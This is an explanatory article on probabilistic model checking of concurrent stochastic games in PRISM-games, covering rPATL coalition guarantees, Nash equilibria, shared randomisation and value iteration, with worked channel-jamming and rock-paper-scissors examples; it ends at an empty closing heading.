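# Model checking coalition guarantees and Nash equilibria in concurrent stochastic games

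## What are concurrent stochastic games, and what does a model checker compute about them?

A concurrent stochastic game (CSG) is a model of several decision-makers who act at the same time, usually repeatedly, in a situation that also changes by chance. Researchers have used CSGs to model users competing for a radio channel, robots crossing the same floor, and attackers and defenders of a computer network. A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes an exact description of a game and computes numbers about it. Some are guarantees, meaning results that a group of players can secure whatever the other players do. Others describe an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. PRISM-games, a model checker developed by researchers at Oxford, Birmingham and Glasgow, computes both for CSGs.

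### One-shot games

Most of the ideas already appear in games that last a single round. Each player picks one action from a finite list without seeing what the others pick, and the combination of actions fixes a payoff for every player. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, start from rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Player 1's payoffs are:

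| Player 1 plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A single table is enough because player 2 always receives the negative of player 1's number. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, or a matrix game.

A player who always chooses rock will lose to any opponent who notices. To be less predictable, the player can use a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over the available actions. The expected payoff is the average of the entries in the table, each weighted by the probability that the two players' independent choices produce it. Suppose player 1 plays rock with probability 1/2, and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. Against an opponent who plays paper, the expected payoff is 1/2 × (−1) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = −1/4. If player 1 instead plays each action with probability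 1/3, the expected payoff is 0 against rock, paper, scissors and every mixture of them.

Player 1 cannot guarantee more than that. Suppose player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Player 1's expected payoff is then p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so at least one of them is zero or less, and an opponent who knows the probabilities can choose the corresponding action.

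Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every matrix game. Every such game has a value v: player 1 has a mixed strategy whose expected payoff is at least v whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has a mixed strategy that holds player 1's expected payoff to at most v whatever player 1 does. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing an optimal mixed strategy in advance, as long as the action drawn from it stays hidden. Player 1 can also secure v without knowing how player 2 thinks.

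In many situations, the players' interests only partly conflict. Each player then needs a separate payoff table, and a two-player game with two tables is called a bimatrix game. Player 2 may have no reason to hold player 1's payoff down, so player 1's worst case can be a poor prediction of what will happen. The usual tool for these games is the Nash equilibrium, a profile (a list of strategies, one for each player) in which no player can raise their own expected payoff by switching strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash proposed the concept in 1950 and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, as Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) recount in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*. The proof needs mixed strategies. Without them, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium, and with them its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability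 one third. Other games have several equilibria with quite different payoffs, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the point with a stag hunt, a standard game about the risks of cooperation. Hunters who cooperate can earn a large payoff, but a hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing. Those who don't cooperate get a small payoff. This version has three hunters. Player 1 faces a coalition of the other two, which acts as a single player and chooses whether neither, one or both of its members cooperate. In each cell, player 1's payoff comes first and the coalition's second.

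| | None of the coalition cooperates | Half cooperates | All cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not cooperate | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Staying out brings player 1 exactly 2 in every column. Cooperating brings anything from 0 to 6, depending on the coalition.

### States, chance and rewards

In a CSG, players make such simultaneous choices repeatedly. The game has a finite set of players and a finite set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. In each state, every player chooses from a list of available actions, and a player with nothing to choose idles. The transition function, usually written δ, maps the current state and the players' joint action to a probability distribution from which the next state is drawn. Labels on the states mark facts of interest, such as "user 1 has sent its message", so that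 questions can refer to them.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a small example in which two users share a wireless channel, each with enough energy for one transmission. At each step, a user with energy left either transmits or waits. A state records, for each user, whether the message has gone through and whether any energy remains. If only one user transmits, the message gets through. If both transmit at once, their signals interfere. Both messages then get through with probability q, and with probability 1 − q both fail and neither user has the energy to try again.

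A strategy in a CSG gives a probability distribution over a player's available actions after every possible history of states and actions. Players therefore know everything that has happened so far, but not what the others are currently choosing. A profile again contains one strategy for each player. Once every player has a strategy, the game is an ordinary random process in which events have definite probabilities.

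For example, if q = 0.6 and both users toss a fair coin in each step to decide whether to transmit, the probability that both messages get through in the first step is 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.15. The first two factors come from the users' strategies and the third from the transition function. To find user 1's overall probability of success, x, we consider the four joint actions in the first step, which are equally likely. If both users transmit, user 1 succeeds with probability 0.6. If exactly one transmits, user 1 succeeds for certain, either at once or later on an empty channel. If both wait, the game returns to where it began. So x = 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × x, which gives x = 13/15, or about 0.87.

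An objective can be based on the probability of an event or on rewards. A reward structure assigns numbers to states and joint actions, and these numbers add up as play proceeds. They can represent something a player wants, such as profit or messages delivered, or something the player wants to limit, such as time or energy. *PRISM-games 3.0*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, presents a more general version of the channel game with several reward structures, one of which adds 1 whenever both users transmit at once. Under the coin-tossing profile above, the expected total of that reward is 1/3, because the first step in which anyone transmits is a collision one time in three and no second collision can follow. An objective may cover a fixed number of steps or run until some event occurs, however long that takes.

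Two simpler models are special cases of CSGs. A turn-based stochastic game (TSG) is a CSG in which exactly one player has a choice in each state, as in chess with dice. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a CSG in which the same player makes every choice, so the result of each choice depends only on chance. The channel game becomes an MDP once one user has spent its energy, because only the other user still has choices to make.

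The choice between these models affects both the payoff a player can guarantee and the strategies the player needs. If rock-paper-scissors is modelled as a turn-based game in which player 2 moves second, player 2 sees player 1's move and can win every round, so player 1's guaranteed payoff drops from 0 to −1. To maximise the probability of reaching a goal in a TSG, a player can pick a single action in each state, but in a CSG the player may have to randomise (Parker, 2023, *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*).

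### What the model checker computes

Model checking began as a way to verify hardware and software. The PRISM manual's description of probabilistic model checking also applies to games. The analyst builds a precise mathematical model of a system and expresses the properties of interest in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The program then analyses the model automatically.

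Unlike simulation, model checking is exhaustive. A simulator would play the channel game thousands of times with the two coin-tossing users and report a success rate near 0.87, with some sampling error. The result would hold only for those two users' behaviour. User 2 could behave in infinitely many other ways, so a model checker cannot try them one by one either. Instead, it covers every reachable state and every joint action in the game's finite description, and solves a small one-shot game in each state to find the results of the best and worst behaviour. Parker argues that exhaustive analysis is useful because it exposes or rules out rare corner cases, and that the case for it is stronger when there are several players.

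For a guarantee, the program first reduces the game to two sides. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, call the result the coalition game: the members of the chosen coalition become one player, and everybody else becomes a single opponent with the opposite aim. Each strategy of the coalition has a worst case, which is the lowest expected result that any behaviour of the opponent can produce. The guaranteed value is the supremum of these worst cases, that is, the best level that the coalition can either reach or come as close to as it likes. (When the numbers are costs, highest and lowest trade places.) In symbols, for an objective X that the coalition wants to make large,

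guaranteed value = sup over σ₁ of ( inf over σ₂ of E[X] ),

where σ₁ ranges over the coalition's strategies, σ₂ over the opponent's, and E[X] is the expected result when they meet. The minimax theorem has a counterpart here. For finite CSGs and the objectives that Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat, the order of sup and inf makes no difference, so the level that the coalition can secure is also the level to which its opponents can hold it.

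Their repeated version of rock-paper-scissors illustrates a guarantee in a game with several states. The players repeat rounds, and player 1 wants to win a round before player 2 does. The value is 1/2. If player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, it wins a round with probability 1/3, loses with probability 1/3, and otherwise draws and plays again. Its probability w of winning first therefore satisfies w = 1/3 + w/3, which gives w = 1/2.

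An equilibrium calculation starts from a separate objective for each side. A game can have many equilibria, so the standard rule in PRISM-games is to choose one with the largest sum of the sides' results, or the smallest sum if each side is trying to minimize its result.

The model checker takes a model and a query. The model is a short text in the PRISM-games language that lists the variables, the actions open to each player, the probabilities and the rewards. In the channel example, each user is a block of a few lines, and another block for the channel holds the success probabilities. The query is a formula in a logic called rPATL. Some queries set a threshold and have a yes-or-no answer. For example, Chen and colleagues ask whether nodes 1 and 2 of a network can together ensure that a protocol terminates within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever nodes 3 and 4 do. Other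 queries have a numerical answer, such as the highest probability with which user 1 can ensure that its message gets through first. In either case, the model checker can also construct a strategy that shows how to play.

These answers all describe the model. If interference on the real channel leaves a success probability of 0.5, a correct calculation with q = 0.6 still gives the wrong figure for the channel.

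### From Shapley's games to PRISM-games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe them as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that the two-player zero-sum version has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. His games ended with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* dropped that condition and gave an algorithm for play that never stops. Shapley's players already moved simultaneously, but the word "concurrent" was added later to distinguish these games from turn-based ones. They are also called Markov games.

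The query language grew out of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which the computer scientists Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman presented in 1997. ATL can express that a coalition has a strategy to achieve a goal regardless of what the others do, but it has no probabilities or rewards. Chen and colleagues added both in rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards), published at a conference in 2012 and in full in 2013. They restricted it to turn-based games and built it into PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems first officially released in 2001. The extension became PRISM-games, first released in February 2012.

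Support for simultaneous moves came later, although algorithms for CSGs had existed for years without implementations or case studies. According to Parker's list of news and papers, PRISM-games was first extended to concurrent games in 2018, and the first paper on verifying stochastic games with Nash equilibria appeared in 2019. The work from both years went into PRISM-games 3.0, which had its full release in May 2020. Version 3.2 added further kinds of equilibrium in November 2023. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses the tool to implement methods for games with uncertain transition probabilities. The newest PRISM-games release in PRISM's news list is 3.2.2, from January 2026. PRISM itself is numbered separately and reached version 4.11 on 9 October 2026, according to its download page.

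## How is a question about a coalition's guaranteed reward written and read?

Every PRISM-games query about a guarantee has the same three parts. A coalition in double angle brackets comes first, then P for a probability or R for an expected reward, and then, in square brackets, the event or running total of interest. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, the formula

⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥1 [ F win₁ ]

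is true if player 1 has a strategy that wins a round sooner or later with probability 1, whatever player 2 does. It is true, because a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 wins every round with probability 1/3 and so cannot go without a win forever, except with probability 0. The formula comes from Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, who adapted rPATL from turn-based to concurrent games.

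### Events and running totals

The brackets after P contain a path formula, which is true or false of a complete play. rPATL has three basic path operators. X φ ("next") means φ holds after one step. φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") means that φ₂ holds at some point and φ₁ holds at every step before that. φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("bounded until") adds that φ₂ must hold within k steps. F φ ("eventually") is short for "true U φ", and ¬ means "not".

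In the rock-paper-scissors model each round takes two steps, one to play and one to restart. Player 1 can guarantee these probabilities:

| Path formula | Meaning | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| X win₁ | player 1 wins the first round | 1/3 |
| F≤3 win₁ | player 1 wins at least one of the first two rounds | 5/9 |
| ¬win₂ U win₁ | player 1 wins a round before player 2 does | 1/2 |
| F win₁ | player 1 wins a round eventually | 1 |

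The second figure is 1 − (2/3)², since player 1 fails only by not winning twice in a row.

R has the name of a reward structure as a superscript, and the brackets after it contain one of three reward formulas. I=k is the reward of the state reached after exactly k steps. C≤k is the total over the first k steps. F φ is the total until φ first holds. If a reward structure adds 1 at the start of each round, the total for F win₁ is the number of rounds player 1 needs to win. The smallest expected number of rounds t that player 1 can guarantee satisfies t = 1 + (2/3)t, so t = 3.

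As Kwiatkowska and colleagues define it, the total for F φ includes the reward for the joint action that leads into the target but not the reward of the target state itself. If a modeller attaches a reward of 10 to the state "goal" and queries the total until "goal", the result will not include the 10. To include it, the modeller has to attach it to the joint action that leads into "goal".

### Thresholds, numbers and nesting

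PRISM's manual page *Property Specification* contrasts the threshold query P>0.5 [ F "error" ], which is true or false, with the numerical query P=? [ F "error" ], which returns the probability from the initial state. In a game, the probability depends on what the players do, so a numerical query must also specify a maximum or minimum, as in Pmax=?, Pmin=?, Rmax=? or Rmin=?.

Formally, a threshold query such as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥q [ψ] means that the coalition C has a single strategy under which ψ has probability at least q, whatever strategy the other players use. To decide the query, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the guaranteed value and compare it with q.

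The definition and the comparison can disagree when the threshold q exactly equals the value. In the channel game, suppose that simultaneous transmissions succeed with probability 0.6 and that user 2 wants to stop user 1's message. User 1 can transmit with a small probability ε in each step until user 2 has spent its energy. User 2's best response is to transmit and hope for a collision, so user 1 succeeds with probability at least 1 − 0.4ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the guaranteed value is 1. But no strategy for user 1 guarantees success with probability 1. If user 1 might transmit in some step, user 2 can transmit in that step too, and if user 1 always waits for user 2 to go first, user 2 can wait forever. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥1 [ F sent₁ ] is false by the definition and true by the comparison. For any threshold below 1, both give the same answer.

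Threshold formulas can also stand inside other formulas. The inner formula picks out a set of states, and the outer formula treats that set like any other label. In the channel game, the formula

⟨⟨2⟩⟩Pmax=? [ X ⟨⟨1⟩⟩P≥1 [ X sent₁ ] ]

gives the highest probability with which user 2 can ensure that, after one step, user 1 is in a position to have its message sent one step later for certain. The inner formula is false in the initial state, where user 2 could cause a collision. It is true once user 1's message has gone through, or once user 2 has transmitted alone and left the channel free. If user 2 transmits with probability p, the outer event has probability 1 − 0.4p when user 1 transmits and p when user 1 waits. User 2 does best where these are equal, at p = 5/7, so the answer is about 0.71.

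User 1 is an opponent in the outer part of this formula and tries to stay out of the favourable states, but in the inner part it is the coalition and uses its position as well as it can. Each pair of double brackets starts a new choice of strategies, so the players' plans for the outer formula don't bind them in the inner one.

### What "max" and "min" refer to

For a reward formula ρ, Rmax is the guaranteed value from the previous section, and Rmin swaps the two sides' aims:

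⟨⟨C⟩⟩Rmax=? [ρ] = sup over σ₁ of ( inf over σ₂ of E[reward] )

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Rmin=? [ρ] = inf over σ₁ of ( sup over σ₂ of E[reward] )

"Max" and "min" refer to the coalition's aim. In an Rmax query, the coalition tries to maximize the total reward while its opponents try to minimize it, so the answer is a lower bound that the coalition can guarantee. In an Rmin query, the coalition tries to minimize the total, typically because the numbers are costs, while its opponents try to maximize it, so the answer is an upper bound that the coalition can guarantee.

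Rmax gives the largest reward the coalition can guarantee whatever its opponents do. It takes the infimum over the opponents' strategies, so it already accounts for the worst case of a coalition that wants a large reward. Rmin gives the lowest level at which the coalition could keep its own reward if everyone else were trying to raise it, which such a coalition would rarely need to know. It's easy to misread the two as the best and worst that could happen to the coalition.

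The same applies to thresholds. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≤0.01 [ F crash ] means that the coalition can keep the probability of a crash at or below 1%, so here the coalition minimises. rPATL also expresses safety this way, because "never crash, with probability at least 0.99" means the same as "crash at some point, with probability at most 0.01".

As noted earlier, swapping the order of sup and inf leaves these values unchanged. Game theorists call a game with this property determined. It follows that

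⟨⟨C⟩⟩Rmax=? [ρ] = ⟨⟨everyone else⟩⟩Rmin=? [ρ].

The right-hand side is defined as an infimum over the other players' strategies of a supremum over the coalition's. Determinacy allows the two to be swapped, which gives the definition of the left-hand side. Both sides refer to the same reward structure, so the identity concerns how far the other players can push down C's reward, not what they earn themselves.

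Determinacy also means that a negative answer shows what the opposing players can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, player 1 cannot guarantee winning first with probability at least 0.6, so player 2 must be able to keep that probability below 0.6. Player 2 can hold it to 1/2 by playing each move with probability 1/3.

### The guarantees in the stag hunt

If we model the stag hunt from the previous section as a CSG with a single step, these are the answers about player 1's reward:

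| Query, with C≤1 in the brackets | Answer |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Rmax=? | 2 |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Rmin=? | 2 |
| ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩Rmax=? | 6 |
| ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩Rmin=? | 0 |

Player 1 can guarantee a reward of 2 by staying out, whatever players 2 and 3 do. Cooperating with probability p > 0 would lower this guaranteed reward, because player 1's expected reward is 2(1 − p) if neither player 2 nor player 3 cooperates.

The second answer is also 2, although the table of payoffs contains a 0. If player 1 wanted a small reward, it could not count on the 0, because that payoff arises only if the coalition refuses to cooperate, and in an Rmin query the coalition tries to push the reward up. Staying out is again the safe choice. The Rmin answer can even be larger than the Rmax answer. If staying out paid 3 instead of 2 when the whole coalition cooperated, Rmax would still be 2 but Rmin would be 3.

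The last two rows put all three players into the coalition, which leaves no opponents. These queries give the full range of player 1's possible rewards, from 0 to 6. Player 1 gets 6 only if everybody cooperates, and gets 0 only by cooperating while the others stay out, so neither player 1 nor the other two can bring about either result alone.

Players 2 and 3 can guarantee a joint reward of 4 if neither of them cooperates. If player 1 stays out, they get only 2 when one of them cooperates and nothing when both do. Player 1 can guarantee itself 2. Full cooperation would bring player 1 a reward of 6 and the coalition 9. Each guarantee assumes that the other side will try to minimise the reward, even if this lowers its own. For example, player 1 would stay out to harm a coalition whose members both cooperate, giving up 4 of its own 6. The equilibrium formulas of rPATL drop this assumption.

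### The coalition as a single player

In the coalition game, the merged player's actions are the joint actions of the coalition's members. The merger leaves the states, probabilities and rewards unchanged. But a mixed strategy for the merged player is a probability distribution over joint actions, so it can correlate the members' random choices, which the members may be unable to do in reality. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, give a minimal example in which two players look at the same fair coin and both play heads or both play tails. No pair of independent mixed strategies has the same effect.

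The difference can be large. Suppose that three players each choose left or right at the same time, and players 2 and 3 catch player 1 only if both pick the same side as player 1. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) analyses the same game, with three players turning over pennies instead of choosing sides.

The hunters can toss a shared coin to decide whether they both go left or both go right. They then catch player 1 with probability 1/2, whichever side player 1 chooses. They can't guarantee more, because player 1 can also toss a coin and escape at least half the time. The answer to ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩Pmax=? [ X caught ] is therefore 1/2.

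Suppose that each hunter has to randomise separately. Player 2 goes left with probability a and player 3 with probability b. They catch player 1 with probability ab if player 1 goes left and (1 − a)(1 − b) if player 1 goes right. The product of these two probabilities is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The smaller of the two is therefore at most 1/4, and player 1 can choose that side. If each hunter flips a fair coin, they catch player 1 with probability exactly 1/4, so the model checker's 1/2 is twice what these hunters can guarantee.

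Player 1's guarantee of escape is 1/2 in both cases. Once player 1's probabilities are fixed, the hunters' best reply is for both to go to the likelier side, which needs no randomness and so no shared coin. In general, opponents who respond to a known strategy don't need to randomise, so merging them into one player never makes a coalition's guarantee too pessimistic. A single player's guarantee does not depend on shared randomness, so only the guarantee of a coalition with two or more members can come out too high.

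Without the shared coin, determinacy fails too. The hunters can guarantee a catch with probability 1/4, while player 1 can only keep that probability from exceeding 1/2. ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩Pmax and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Pmin are equal in the coalition game, but not when the hunters randomise separately. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, call a team's loss from separate randomisation its defensive gap and show that it can grow with the size of the team. In the catching game, k hunters who must all pick the right side guarantee 1/2 with a shared coin but only 1/2ᵏ without one, which is 1/8 for three hunters.

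Game theorists have studied the case without shared randomness since *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) describes the setting as a team with a common payoff facing one adversary, where the team members can talk before play but must then randomise independently. Von Stengel and Koller proved that the team profile with the highest guaranteed payoff is always part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. In the catching game, this is the equilibrium in which all three players toss separate coins. The game also has equilibria that are worse for the team, such as the one in which both hunters go left and player 1 goes right. The hunters then never catch anyone, but neither can do better by switching sides alone.

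Shared randomness also makes the computation much easier. With it, the game is a two-player zero-sum game, which can be solved in polynomial time. *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, a 2016 paper, reports that the version with independent randomisation is FNP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient general method for it.

Other logics use the same double brackets in the stricter sense. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) and *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) use PATL, a relative of rPATL without rewards, and define a coalition strategy as a list of individual strategies, one for each member. Under that definition, the highest probability of a catch that the hunters can enforce is 1/4.

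The assumption is harmless in some games. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses in each state, so there is nothing to coordinate. In the stag hunt, players 2 and 3 secure their 4 without randomising. The assumption matters when the coalition's strategy requires two or more members to randomise together in the same state. They then need a common source of random numbers that their opponents cannot read. Farina notes that they can get one without communicating during play, because a common signal such as a clock can seed a random number generator for each member. In the catching game, player 1 must not be able to run the same generator.

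Merging the members also assumes that they want the same thing. In the stag hunt, players 2 and 3 can guarantee a combined reward of 4, but the query does not specify how they would divide it.

### Plays that never reach the target

A total "until φ" needs a rule for plays in which φ never holds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues follow PRISM's default and give such plays an infinite reward. This makes sense when the reward measures something to be minimised, such as travel time. A robot that might break down on its way to a goal should not have a short expected travel time just because time stops adding up after a breakdown. But under this rule, even a one-in-a-million chance of never arriving makes the expected total infinite.

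For a coalition that wants a large reward, the rule turns failure into the best possible outcome. Consider the channel game with a reward of 1 for each collision, and let both users work together to maximise the expected number of collisions until user 1's message is sent:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩Rmax=? [ F sent₁ ]

The answer is infinite, even though no play contains more than one collision, because the users can wait forever and never send the message. More generally, an Rmax query of this kind returns infinity wherever the coalition can keep the probability of reaching the target below 1, however small the rewards are.

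The 2018 version of rPATL for concurrent games instead adds up rewards as usual when a play never reaches the target. Under that rule the answer is 1, since both users can transmit at once. A third convention gives such plays a total of 0. With q = 0.6 the answer is then 0.6, because the collision counts only if the messages get through. The same game and reward structure thus give 0.6, 1 or infinity, depending on the convention.

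The rule can also change the meaning of a threshold. Kwiatkowska and colleagues discuss two robots on a grid, each heading for its own goal, and offer this nested query:

⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩Pmax=? [ F ⟨⟨rbt₂⟩⟩R≥10 [ F goal₂ ] ]

where the reward counts steps. They describe it as the highest probability with which the first robot can get to a state where the second robot's expected time to its goal is at least 10 steps. Under their own definitions, though, the inner formula is true wherever the second robot can make its own journey last at least 10 steps. A robot that can wander around the grid forever can always do that, because a journey that never ends counts as infinitely long. To express that the first robot can hold up the second, the inner coalition should be the first robot: ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩R≥10 [ F goal₂ ].

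When a coalition wants to collect a large reward, the analyst can avoid the problem by using the total reward over a fixed number of steps, C≤k, which is finite whether or not play reaches a target. If the target matters, the analyst can first use ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P<1 [ F φ ] to check whether the coalition can keep the probability of reaching it below 1. When that formula is true, Rmax is infinite because of the convention, whatever the rewards in the model are.

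## How are the guaranteed minimum and maximum rewards computed?

PRISM-games computes a guaranteed value by working backwards from the end of play. Suppose it already has the value of every state with n − 1 steps left. With n steps left, each joint action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, so the players face a one-shot matrix game in each state. The program solves these games to get the values for n steps, then does the same for n + 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use this recursion for all of rPATL's guarantee queries. If a formula contains other formulas, they evaluate the innermost one first.

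A small game with two radio channels, A and B, illustrates the calculation. In each time slot, a sender and a jammer each pick a channel at the same time. If they pick the same one, the jammer blocks the message; otherwise, the message arrives with probability 0.8. After a failure, both choose again in the next slot. The game has two states, "trying" and "delivered".

### The matrix game in each state

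The program first builds the coalition game. Then, for each state, it creates a matrix with a row for each joint action of the coalition and a column for each joint action of the opponents. A coalition of three players with two actions each would give eight rows. Here the sender acts alone, and the matrix has two rows and two columns.

The entry for row a and column b in state s is

z(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + sum over s′ of ( δ(s, a, b)(s′) × vₙ₋₁(s′) ),

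where r is the reward of the state plus that of the joint action, δ gives the probability of each next state s′, and vₙ₋₁ is the value with n − 1 steps left. The value of this matrix game is vₙ(s).

Take the query ⟨⟨sender⟩⟩Pmax=? [ F≤k delivered ]. It concerns a probability, so there are no rewards to add. "Delivered" always has the value 1, and "trying" has the value 0 when no slots are left. With one slot left, the matrix for "trying" is:

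| | Jammer on A | Jammer on B |
|---|---|---|
| Sender on A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sender on B | 0.8 | 0 |

The program finds the value of a matrix game by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Let xᵢ be the probability with which the coalition plays row i, and zᵢⱼ the entry in row i and column j. For a matrix with l rows, the problem is to

maximise v
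subject to x₁z₁ⱼ + … + xₗzₗⱼ ≥ v for every column j,
x₁ + … + xₗ = 1, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i.

Each column constraint requires an expected payoff of at least v against that column. Mixtures of columns need no extra constraints, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of these payoffs.

The sender's constraints are 0.8x_B ≥ v when the jammer is on A and 0.8x_A ≥ v when the jammer is on B. The largest possible v is 0.4, reached at x_A = x_B = 1/2. This game is matching pennies with different payoffs. In matching pennies, the players win or lose 1 depending on whether two coins match. Kwiatkowska and colleagues solve it in their 2022 overview and find the same half-and-half strategy.

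Now suppose the channels differ, and a message on a free channel B arrives with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8. The constraints become 0.4x_B ≥ v and 0.8x_A ≥ v, and the solution is x_A = 1/3, x_B = 2/3 and v ≈ 0.27. The sender should use the worse channel twice as often as the better one, because if it favoured the better channel, the jammer would block that channel.

For a Pmin or Rmin query, the program can rely on determinacy and compute what the opponents guarantee as maximisers.

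### A fixed number of steps

With two slots left, a failed attempt is worth 0.4 instead of 0, because the sender can still guarantee 0.4 in the last slot. The entry is 0.4 if both players pick the same channel and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 if they pick different ones. The sender's best strategy is again to toss a coin, and the value is the average of the two entries, 0.64. With three slots left, the entries are 0.64 and 0.928, and the value is 0.784. In general, the sender can guarantee delivery within k slots with probability 1 − 0.6ᵏ.

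This method, called backward induction, is exact apart from rounding. It solves k linear programs for each state instead of going through every possible history. In the sender's game there are 4ᵏ sequences of joint actions, which is more than a million for ten slots, but the method solves only ten small linear programs.

The same recursion handles the other bounded queries, with different starting values and rewards:

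| Query | Value with no steps left | Reward added in each step |
|---|---|---|
| P [ φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ] | 1 where φ₂ holds, otherwise 0 | none |
| R [ I=k ] | the reward of the state | none |
| R [ C≤k ] | 0 | the reward of the state and the joint action |

For the "until" query, states where φ₂ holds keep the value 1, and states where neither φ₁ nor φ₂ holds keep the value 0. A "next" query needs only one round, and its matrix entries are the probabilities of moving to a state where the formula holds.

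### Play without a fixed end

A query such as ⟨⟨sender⟩⟩Rmin=? [ F delivered ] sets no limit on the number of steps. If the reward is 1 per slot, the answer is the smallest expected number of slots that the sender can guarantee. Because there is no last step to work back from, the program uses value iteration, which starts from 0 and applies the recursion until the numbers appear to settle.

If t is the current estimate for "trying", the matrix entry is 1 + t when both players pick the same channel and 1 + 0.2t when they pick different ones. Each player picks a channel by coin toss, so the new estimate is the average of the two entries, 1 + 0.6t. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.176 and so on. The estimate after n steps is the expected number of slots that the sender uses out of the first n, which is 1.96 for n = 3. The estimates approach 2.5, the solution of t = 1 + 0.6t.

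The program needs a rule for when to stop iterating. Chen and colleagues' algorithm for turn-based games stops when no state's value changes by more than a chosen threshold from one iteration to the next. The 2020 algorithm for concurrent games uses the relative change instead. With a threshold of 0.001 on the absolute change, the sender's calculation stops after 15 iterations at about 2.4988. The last change was 0.0008, but the estimate is still 0.0012 too low. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) point out in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* that the error in other games can be far larger than the threshold.

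For an unbounded probability, the program can avoid some of this work by using graph algorithms to find the states whose value is exactly 0 or exactly 1. These algorithms depend only on which transitions are possible. In the sender's game, they return 1 for "trying", because a sender who keeps tossing a coin eventually gets the message through with probability 1. Value iteration alone would produce 0.4, 0.64, 0.784 and so on, without ever reaching 1.

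### What changes when the players take turns

To model the same situation as a turn-based game, the analyst has to decide who moves first. Each slot then takes two steps, with an extra state in between that records the first player's choice. Only one player chooses in each state, so the matrix has a single row or column. Its value is the smallest entry if the opponents choose and the largest if the coalition does, so linear programming is unnecessary. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues takes a maximum or minimum in each state in this way.

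If the jammer moves second, it sees the sender's channel and blocks it in every slot. Choosing a channel at random doesn't help the sender, because the jammer sees the choice before acting. The sender therefore cannot guarantee any chance of delivery, and the expected number of slots is infinite. If the sender moves second, it always picks the free channel. Delivery then succeeds with probability 0.8 in each slot, so the expected number of slots is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

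| | Guaranteed probability of delivery within 1, 2 and 3 slots | Expected slots |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer sees the sender's choice | 0, 0, 0 | infinite |
| Both choose at once | 0.4, 0.64, 0.784 | 2.5 |
| Sender sees the jammer's choice | 0.8, 0.96, 0.992 | 1.25 |

Randomisation matters only in the middle row. If the sender chose simultaneously but followed a fixed rule, such as "always A" or "alternate between A and B", it would do no better than in the top row, because the guarantee must hold against a jammer who knows the rule. If the sender tosses a coin instead, even that jammer can't predict the next choice.

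The simultaneous value always lies between the two turn-based values, since seeing the other side's move never hurts a player. Sometimes all three are equal, so a turn-based model gives the correct value. In an example from the 2018 paper by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a single investor decides when to invest and the market decides when to bar the investor. Letting them move simultaneously brought the investor no extra profit, because the market has the same information as the investor and can work out when investing is best without seeing the decision.

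In other models, the order of moves largely determines the result. The same paper describes a game in which a defender chooses a library of detection tools and an attacker chooses an attack. Each library detects only certain attacks, so an attacker who sees the defender's choice can pick one that the library misses. The result of a turn-based version would mostly reflect the advantage of moving second.

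### Infinite totals and free waiting

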